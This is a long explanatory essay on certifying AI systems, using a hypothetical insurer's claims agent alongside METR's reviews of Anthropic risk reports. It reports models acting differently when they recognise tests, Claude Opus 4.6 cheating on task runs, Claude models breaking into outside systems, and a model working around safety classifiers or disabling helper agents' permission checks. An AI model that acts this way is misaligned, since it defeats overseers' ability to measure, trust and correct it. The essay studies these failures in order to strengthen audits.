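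For well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence that it would carry out its own decision was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower and reasoned more often. These average differences were highly statistically significant but small.

Claude's behaviour changed much more for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its decisions fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the usual range for the public. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype, Claude's suspicion was 14 points higher than for the public. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are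 not evidence about the people named, and think the behaviour almost certainly arose unintentionally in training.

They then tested 24 models from six families with Askell's identity and four controls. Confidence fell in 22 of them, with a statistically significant fall in 16, and no model showed a significant rise. The study also gives figures for the change that Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce described in models' reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30 per cent of traces, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the clear exception among recent models, mentioning the user in 63 per cent.

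The study has limits that matter to a certifier. It mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded, not how they performed in critical work. Zhong and colleagues chose the tasks after a pilot study and dropped several that showed no effect, many of which asked fairly objective questions. The effects also depended on the model. In a full repeat with GLM-5.2, Askell had only the 45th-largest effect.

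These limits make a large effect on insurance decisions less likely, because a policy often gives a definite answer. Detailed marking instructions may also help, since three of the four sets that Zhong and colleagues tried removed the grading difference. The certifier can still check the insurer's agent by sending the same claims under the names of an unknown claimant, a well-known consumer journalist and an employee of the certifier. If the journalist's claims succeed more often, a test that used only famous names would have made the agent look more generous than it is.

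### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently in official emissions tests than on the road. Their engine software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and running time to detect when a car was in a laboratory test, and then ran the emissions controls at full effect. In ordinary driving the software reduced those controls, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US law allowed.

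Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2013, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They fitted portable emissions instruments to three diesel cars and drove them through cities, on motorways and in the hills. Two were Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in a California laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, which showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road.

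The researchers published their results in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015, after US regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, it admitted that it had installed the software. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

No number of extra laboratory tests would have exposed the Volkswagens, and the same is true of an AI system that recognises its tests. If the insurer's agent made wrongful denials 20 times as often in real use as in the test, it could still make 4,000 a month despite the clean result, and another million test claims without an error would not reveal the problem.

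The road measurements were persuasive because they measured the same pollutant, in the same units, as the laboratory test. An AI certifier could likewise measure the insurer's wrongful-denial rate on both test claims and real claims the agent has decided. For comparison, as with the BMW in the road tests, it could also check how often human claims handlers wrongly deny similar claims. If humans wrongly deny difficult claims as often as the agent does, the agent's higher error rate in real use may have nothing to do with recognising tests.

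The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software to deceive regulators, but the identity effects that Zhong and colleagues found were probably an accident of training, and OpenAI's agents looked worse in tests than in use. A gas analyser can measure emissions without human judgement, but someone who understands the policy has to judge whether a denial was wrongful. Volkswagen's software reacted to a few signals from a fixed laboratory routine, whereas a language model may respond to almost any detail of the text it is given.

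### What a certifier can do about it

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model when it does not think they are looking. The insurer's certifier could do this by picking decisions at random from the agent's real work and asking claims handlers to decide the same cases again. The agent has already made these decisions, so the check cannot affect them.

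Sampling only denials would be much more efficient. If the agent denies 10 per cent of claims, it issues 20,000 denials a month, and every wrongful denial is among them. A random sample of 3,000 denials with no errors would show that at most about 0.1 per cent of denials are wrongful, or about 20 a month. The original test used the same number of cases and gave a bound ten times as high.

Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". The insurer can tolerate this weakness because it can apologise and pay the claimant. But waiting for a failure in real use would defeat the purpose of testing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Sampling is difficult even for the insurer, because its files contain medical details that the certifier's staff would need a lawful reason to read. The handlers also see only what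 is in the file, so if the agent told a claimant that a necessary document was optional, they will wrongly confirm the denial.

The insurer could find problems earlier by having the agent decide live claims for a month while only the human decisions took effect. The certifier would then compare the two sets of decisions before a mistake by the agent could lose any claimant money. This requires a month of human work on top of the agent's. It also works poorly for agents that take several steps, because the agent's second step may depend on how a claimant would have answered its first. The Institute for Security and Technology favours a gradual release with continuous monitoring and repeated authorisation, because it holds that tests before release are necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. A gradual release limits how many people a fault can harm at first, though the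 first users still bear the risk.

More realistic tests would help with harms that must be found before the system is in real use. A certifier can copy the form of real records, keep ordinary spelling mistakes and replace invented companies with plausible detail. Some tests also replay a recorded conversation and insert words that the model supposedly wrote earlier. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models can notice such insertions, because a model that notices them may behave differently. Models also improve, so the next one may recognise a test that seemed realistic last year. The certifier can check this by mixing its test cases with real ones and asking the model to tell them apart. A poor score is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may use clues that it doesn't report when asked.

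A certifier with access to the model's internals can intervene more directly. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem located internal activity associated with test recognition, then strengthened or weakened it and observed how the model's behaviour changed. If the insurer's agent made no more wrongful denials with this activity weakened, the certifier could be more confident in the clean result. But the intervention may change other things about the model, so any new errors might have nothing to do with test recognition. It may also leave some test recognition intact, so a reassuring result could be misleading.

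The most useful number for a certifier would be the gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and in real use, measured on comparable decisions. OpenAI has begun to track this gap for its own agents. An outside certifier could repeat the comparison only if the developer supplied records of real use, and the parties would have to agree which real decisions matched which tests. Until someone has measured the gap for the insurer's agent, the certificate should state that the limit of 200 wrongful denials a month was established only on test claims. A developer whose model might cause a catastrophe has even less real use to compare with tests, so its certifier must look for other evidence in the company's records.

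## Checking the developer's records and its argument that risk is low

Some frontier developers now explain in writing why they think the risk from their models is low. Anthropic calls these documents risk reports. The conclusion of such a report depends on many smaller claims about what a model can do, how staff trained it and which safeguards were running, and a certifier tests the conclusion by checking those claims.

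### Testing a written claim

Suppose the insurer states that last year a claims handler reviewed every denial above £5,000 before it went out, and that the agent caused 12 incidents. The certifier could pick 50 entries from the review log and find the matching denial for each. This would show that the logged reviews concerned real denials, but a denial that nobody reviewed won't be in the log. To find unreviewed denials, the certifier has to pick 50 denials above £5,000 from the system that sends the letters and check that each has a review timestamped before the letter went out.

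Incident records need the same treatment. Checking the 12 entries in the log shows whether staff described those incidents accurately, but not whether they left any out. To find out, the certifier could take 40 upheld complaints from the customer-service inbox and look for them in the log. If six are missing, there were more than 12 incidents.

Repeating a calculation can expose misleading wording as well as errors. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had read the private version, used figures in it to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The private version also said that the overall factor could plausibly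 exceed two, though Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. The public sentence was defensible, but it did not show readers how close to two the estimate was.

The certifier can then go back to the people named in the records. If the insurer's log shows that one handler completed 60 reviews in an hour, the certifier can ask her to do one while it watches.

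Gaps in the records are harder to find. A skipped number in a series of incident reports is worth asking about, and so is a month with no recorded incidents, which may mean that the agent ran well or that the logging stopped.

Logs can also be false. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in which agents at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. If a certifier read 40 transcripts from such a collection, about three would be spoofed. Certifiers should therefore compare an agent's logs with records the agent cannot alter, such as those of an outside network provider.

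### Whether a control worked throughout the period

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is meant to cover whether a control worked throughout a period. A written procedure or a demonstration on the day of the visit does not show this.

A random sample can easily miss a short failure. Suppose the insurer's reviews stopped for one week, so that about 2 per cent of the year's large denials went out unchecked. A random sample of 25 has only a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the certifier would need 149 for a 95 per cent chance. A count of reviews per day would reveal the empty week. The certifier can also look closely at the days when a control is most likely to lapse, such as those after a software update or just before a launch.

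A control can run every day but cover only a small share of activity. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code from 10 per cent coverage to nearly 100 per cent. A developer could truthfully write "we monitor this tool" at either figure, so a certifier should ask what share of activity the monitor examines and how the developer chose that share.

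A certifier should also ask what happened to the items a control failed to process. Anthropic scanned Claude Opus 4.6's training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Staff had then looked through these and found them no more worrying than the rest. This substantially reduced METR's uncertainty, although METR described the human check as basic.

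### The pilot review, October 2025

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented examples of this work on frontier AI. The first review covered Anthropic's pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave three main reasons: the models were unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide what they were doing on such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. The report then considered nine routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research.

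According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal critique of the report, sample data from alignment tests of Opus 4, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model had not crossed an important capability threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

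METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in any way that would silently reduce a relevant capability, and whether staff had ever seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers so that they could check them.

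METR also wanted to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, to check whether they would independently describe the same facts. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR approach other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one such employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, but a single employee can confirm only the facts they know.

METR learned more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Its staff had misunderstood one another about the training methods. A reviewer who accepted the first answer would have repeated the mistake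 in their own conclusions.

Anthropic's case for Opus 4 relied partly on the model's similarity to earlier models, so METR asked how much more effective computing power had gone into training it. Effective computing power also takes account of better training methods. Anthropic supplied estimates and some of its methodology, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic answered that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of its safety policy, which an outsider has even less chance of checking.

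METR agreed that the risk was low. It rated an issue "significant" if it made a claim meaningfully uncertain and "critical" if it was likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues and three significant ones. One was that the model's recognition that it was being tested might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic claimed. Another was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed for some of the nine routes.

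Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable. Only those covering the computing estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 mattered to its assessment. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the estimate of computing power.

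An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had resolved many of the earlier issues by revising its report, although some of the final issues were new. This is a good reason to have an outsider read a draft, but it also means that the published report makes Anthropic's unaided argument look better than it was.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 report, March 2026

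Anthropic similarly claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The company showed METR the full text, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed with the conclusion but was less convinced by the argument. It was "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The report had not analysed in depth whether the model recognised when it was being tested, or how its behaviour changed if it did. METR also found very little evidence that put an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

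METR compared the report with its own evidence. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models, but it gave METR reason to doubt that Anthropic's assessment had caught every kind of bad behaviour. A reviewer can notice what a developer's report omits much more easily if it has tested the model itself.

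In a private answer to METR, Anthropic disclosed that some experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the other experiments. A certifier that finds an error by chance should also become more inclined to expect others, because the error is evidence about how carefully the developer checked the rest.

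METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release does not have that evidence.

Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, which Anthropic had also said. It thought Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. It judged that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. METR also reworded one minor point in its own review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

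Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It had agreed that METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic received METR's draft review on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. It published reviews of both versions of the report and listed the issues it had removed. METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the first version. An outsider who reads only the second review cannot tell which weaknesses the developer had failed to notice, though a developer deserves credit for improving its argument.

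### The automated-research section, May 2026

The third case concerned the risk that a model automates scientific research and so speeds up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way. The models had become too good for most of Anthropic's standard autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

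In the published result, none of the 16 respondents believed that Opus 4.6 could take over the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, even with better supporting software. METR had already pointed out in its March review that three of them originally called this likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and METR understood that all of them had changed their answers.

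For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR obtained the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The review reports that one of the five employees had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had thought this employee "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. METR had repeated the error in its earlier March review because it relied on the summary in Anthropic's documents.

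A more serious weakness was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40 per cent or at one in a thousand. A 40 per cent chance would be alarming, so the survey could hardly support a claim that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because its table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company pressed these employees hard in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because its own experiments with software developers had found such judgements unreliable.

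METR objected to the reasoning as well as the survey. The report had ruled out only full automation, but a model that cannot fully replace researchers might still carry out all their experiments while humans choose the direction. This alone could greatly accelerate AI progress.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion on the basis of other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so during its months in public use. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic and rated some of the issues critical. A news story that reported only METR's agreement would have omitted the more useful finding, that the report's support for its conclusion was inadequate.

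The report had no marked redactions for METR to assess, though it drew on internal evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic again had a veto over the review, but did not use it or redact anything. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and by saying that employees had considered only "modest" improvements to the supporting software, a word used in the survey but not in the report. In an updated review based on these expected changes, METR removed one significant and one minor issue. It still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because correcting the count does not make the survey more informative. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent.

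### More access in autumn 2026

METR later reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but requested only minor changes.

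The other review was part of the study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

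After Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing, which they could not learn from a bare notice of redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, though METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous.

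In all these cases METR worked under an agreement with the company it was reviewing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR piloted a different arrangement in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined how each company used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March, rather than focusing on a particular product release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report*.

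The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required a company's approval.

A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether another joined and left after seeing its private report. If the companies with the worst findings were the most likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it is.

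Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been redacted without a note.

METR also disclosed other compromises. Its wish to keep good working relationships with the companies affected the terms it offered and some smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but wanting future access gave METR a reason to judge unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones. METR stood by its conclusions,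 but said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

### The investigation of Claude's incidents

After an incident, a reviewer has a specific event to reconstruct. In July 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, METR set out which questions an outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents should answer and what access it might need. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. The investigation will initially run for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

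Anthropic originally scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, before METR's investigation began, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the first search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The company might have found the missing set anyway, but assembling a complete collection for an outsider forced it to check which transcripts the collection should include.

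Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. A certifier that had confirmed the July account by reading the same reasoning would have made the same mistake. Anthropic found the problem by changing the evidence in the transcripts and running the model again.

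METR has not yet published its own findings. In late November, its list of publications contained no report on the four incidents, and its home page still showed none on 5 December. The first eight weeks of the work have probably passed, but METR may have extended it.

### Why a determined developer could defeat such a review

These reviews can show whether a developer's argument follows from its evidence, and whether its public report matches the documents the reviewer saw. They can also catch honest mistakes, as the questions about training pressure and the survey did. They are less able to show that the developer has disclosed everything relevant.

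METR acknowledged this when it published the pilot review. For many claims, it had assumed that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it said its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic chose most of the documents, wrote the answers to the checklist and calculated the computing estimates that METR could not verify. A dishonest company in that position could have left out an unfavourable test, and METR might never have known to ask for it.

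Interviewing more staff improves the chance of discovering a concealed test but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose 5 per cent of the relevant staff know about the test. If interviewees are chosen at random, one interview has a 5 per cent chance of reaching someone who knows, and fifteen have about a 54 per cent chance of reaching at least one. If the developer picks the interviewees, the chance could be zero. Someone who knows about the test must also realise that it matters and be willing to mention it.

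A stronger review would let the certifier take records directly from the developer's systems and choose its own sample, as the higher assurance levels require. Until developers agree to that, a certifier can make deception riskier by requiring a named employee to sign each important answer and by letting other staff read it. To conceal a failed test, a company would then need one employee to sign a false statement and every colleague who knew about the test to stay silent.

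## Writing the report so that a regulator can use it

A certifier may finish an examination with thousands of pages of test results, logs and interview notes. The official who receives its report may have one afternoon to read it and decide whether to question the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for these reports that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. This helps officials find what they need, but they can compare two companies' reports only if both also give the same facts in the same units.

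### Operational facts to report every time

A certifier can establish the following facts for almost any AI system in use.

| Fact | Unit | Evidence | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version and dates** | Hash or version number of each component; first and last day in use | Comparison of the tested files with those on the public servers | One product name covers several versions |
| **Volume of use** | Decisions a month, and people affected | Server records that agree with invoices | The count leaves out use inside the company |
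| **Error rate** | Errors per 1,000 decisions, with the upper bound, the confidence level and the number of cases | Random sample of real cases that people have decided again | Test cases differ from real ones; the average hides a badly served group |
| **Incidents and response times** | Incidents a month; hours from start to discovery, and from discovery to containment | Incident log checked against complaints and outside records | A narrow definition of "incident"; the clock starts only at discovery |
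| **Human overrides** | Share of decisions that people review, and share of those that they change | Timestamped review log; deliberate errors planted among the cases | A low rate can mean a good system or inattentive reviewers |
| **Power to stop the system** | Named post; minutes from the order to the system's last action | Timed drill without warning | The drill covers one copy of the system and leaves others running |
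| **Known exclusions** | List of systems, uses, languages and periods left out | Scope agreement compared with the company's full list of systems | Nobody can list what nobody has thought of |

A rate is hard to use without the total it was calculated from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or ran helper agents with their permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). This is much more useful than "very rarely" because it gives an upper limit and shows that the figure covers only monitored use. But the card's summary does not give the number of completions. At that rate, there would be fewer than 100 cases in a million completions, but there could be tens of thousands in a billion.

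A report should measure response time both from when a problem began and from when the developer learned of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A report that gave only the 90 minutes would be accurate but would make the company look far more alert than it was.

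The override rate is the easiest of these facts to misread, because a low rate can mean either that the agent is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss its errors. Suppose the insurer's claims handlers review 2,000 large denials a month and overrule 20 of them, a rate of 1 per cent. The insurer might present this as proof that its agent is nearly always right. To test this, the certifier could plant 50 invented denials that are clearly wrong. If the handlers overrule 45 of them, they are paying attention, and the low rate suggests that the agent is rarely wrong. If they overrule only 5, they catch about one wrong denial in ten, so the 20 real denials they overruled suggest that about 200 of the 2,000 were wrong.

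A written procedure saying that the head of claims can stop the agent is also weak evidence that this would work in practice. If the agent has already queued 300 denial letters, they may still go out even if the head of claims switches it off within a minute. The certifier could ask for a drill during normal operations and count the letters sent after the order to stop.

Illinois requires large developers to publish their summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in a machine-readable format, but it does not require the same of auditors' reports. From 2029, a state agency must publish a yearly report with combined, anonymous information about safety incidents. The agency will struggle to use the audits for this if their findings aren't comparable, for example if one auditor counts incidents per month and another writes that they were "infrequent".

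Two reports can state the same finding even though the criteria have changed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. An official who read "threshold not crossed" in two successive reports could easily miss that the threshold had changed. The certifier should print the criterion beside each finding and mark any change since the last report.

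### Scott's warning about legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott gives the classic account of what can go wrong when officials make something legible. He describes German foresters who measured a forest by the timber it would yield, then replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones did much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and variety that kept the soil healthy but did not appear in their tables.

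If the regulator watches only wrongful denials, the insurer could similarly set its agent to leave difficult claims undecided. The error rate would look excellent while thousands of claimants waited for months. The certifier would see this only if it also counted undecided claims or asked phone staff what people were complaining about.

The best reply to Scott is that his villagers were weaker than the state and could be protected from taxes and conscription by a confusing local system of land rights, whereas a frontier developer's obscurity protects a powerful company from the people its models may harm. Scott also recognised that states use the same simplified records to provide welfare. His warning is still a good reason to leave room in the report for observations that don't fit its standard categories, and to change some of the measures each year so that companies cannot manage only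 the numbers they expect to report.

### What no certifier can attest

Some of the statements that readers most want are beyond any certifier, however good its access. It can usually offer a narrower statement instead.

| What a reader may want to hear | Why no certifier can attest it | What the certifier can state |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no unknown ways of failing | People search for the failures they can imagine | Which methods the testers used, for how long, and which planted faults they found |
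| The company will keep its safeguards | Managers can change their minds the day after the report | Who can remove a safeguard, and whom they must tell |
| The developer disclosed everything relevant | The certifier cannot ask for a record it has never heard of | Which records it took directly from the company's systems and which the company selected |
| Nobody will get past the filter | Attackers learn, and future ones may have better tools | How many people attacked it, for how long, and how far they got |
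| The system is safe | "Safe" depends on how much risk the public should accept | How the measured risk compares with a stated limit |

More evidence would not solve the problem in the last row. A certifier can show that an agent wrongly denies at most one claim in a thousand, but lawmakers or regulators have to decide whether that rate is acceptable. If the certifier writes "safe", it makes that decision for them, probably without saying so.

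### Three truthful reports of one test

Even a well-chosen fact can lead readers to different conclusions depending on its framing, the words, units, comparisons and scope in which the certifier presents it. The insurer's agent wrongly denied none of 3,000 test claims, which puts the upper bound at about 0.1 per cent, or 200 of its 200,000 claims a month. The certifier could truthfully write any of these sentences:

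- "The agent made no wrongful denials in a test of 3,000 claims."
- "We are 95 per cent confident that the agent wrongly denies no more than 0.1 per cent of claims like those in the test."
- "On the test evidence, we cannot rule out that the agent wrongly denies 200 people a month."

Someone who reads the first sentence will probably conclude that the agent doesn't make this mistake. The insurer would put that sentence in an advertisement, since 3,000 sounds like a lot and no upper bound is given.

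The second sentence includes the bound, but many readers will see 0.1 per cent as practically nothing. They would need to know the number of claims to work out that it could mean 2,400 people a year. Some will also misread "95 per cent confident" as meaning that the agent is right 95 per cent of the time.

The third makes the possible harm easy to picture, but readers may forget "cannot rule out" and remember "200 people a month". A newspaper might then report that the agent wrongly denies 200 claims a month, although the certifier has found no wrongful denials.

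Comparing the agent with human handlers would change the impression again. If handlers wrongly deny 1 in 200 similar claims, the certifier can use the same test to state that the agent makes at most a fifth as many wrongful denials. The certifier would have to measure the handlers on comparable claims, because an insurer could make almost any agent look good by choosing its worst office for the comparison.

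### The same risk as a percentage and as a frequency

Framing affects specialists too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether patients hospitalised with mental disorders would harm someone within six months of discharge. In part of this work, clinicians read another expert's risk estimate and decided whether to discharge the patient. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, while others read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so.

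Slovic, Peters and colleagues report in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* that 41 per cent of clinicians who read a patient's risk as a frequency refused to discharge him, compared with 21 per cent of those who read the mathematically identical percentage. Clinicians also rated the patient, Mr. Jones, as more dangerous when they read "10 out of every 100" than when they read "10 per cent".

Follow-up studies suggested that the percentage made the clinicians picture one person who would probably do no harm, while the frequency made them picture the violent patients among the hundred. Slovic and colleagues relate this to an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Participants often chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt that more red beans gave them a better chance.

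The clinicians' figures may not apply directly to a regulator's office. The clinicians made decisions about a patient on paper and faced no consequences. The data came from three surveys with response rates of only 28, 42.6 and 46.6 per cent (Slovic and Monahan 2013, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*). *Communicating Violence Risk*, a 2002 follow-up with 226 clinical psychologists, found that frequencies led to more cautious decisions only among those who worked in forensic facilities. An official who deals with AI incidents every week might or might not react as the forensic psychologists did. Still, a difference of 20 percentage points among experienced professionals suggests that wording affects experts as well as the public.

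In the 2000 study, Slovic and colleagues also found that clinicians judged patients less likely to do harm when the response scale had more options for small probabilities. METR recommended such options for Anthropic's survey of its employees. The finer scale would be more informative, but it might also lower the estimates by itself. A certifier that compares surveys from different years should check that they used the same scale.

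If every format pushes readers in some direction, the certifier can at least give more than one. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 study of jurors and advises expert witnesses to present the risk of violence in several formats together. For the insurer, a fair report might read:

> Version 4.1 wrongly denied none of 3,000 test claims. An agent that wrongly denied 1 claim in 1,000 (about 200 of the insurer's 200,000 claims a month) would pass this test about one time in twenty. We did not measure wrongful denials in live use.

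The parties should agree on the format before anyone sees the results. Otherwise an insurer will ask for the format that makes its result look best, such as the frequency of its successes if the result is good or a small percentage if it is bad. A regulator could go further and prescribe one format for every company.

Numbers may help less with catastrophic risks. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that when an outcome is emotionally powerful, people hardly respond to changes in its probability, even from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. A report that lowers the estimated chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in a million may leave readers as worried as before. Stating what the company or the regulator has promised to do at each level of risk would help readers see whether the change has any practical effect.

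### "Very low but not negligible"

Developers often describe these risks only in words. The summary table of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, gives no probabilities. Anthropic rated the risks of its models committing sabotage and helping with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated automated research "very low" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

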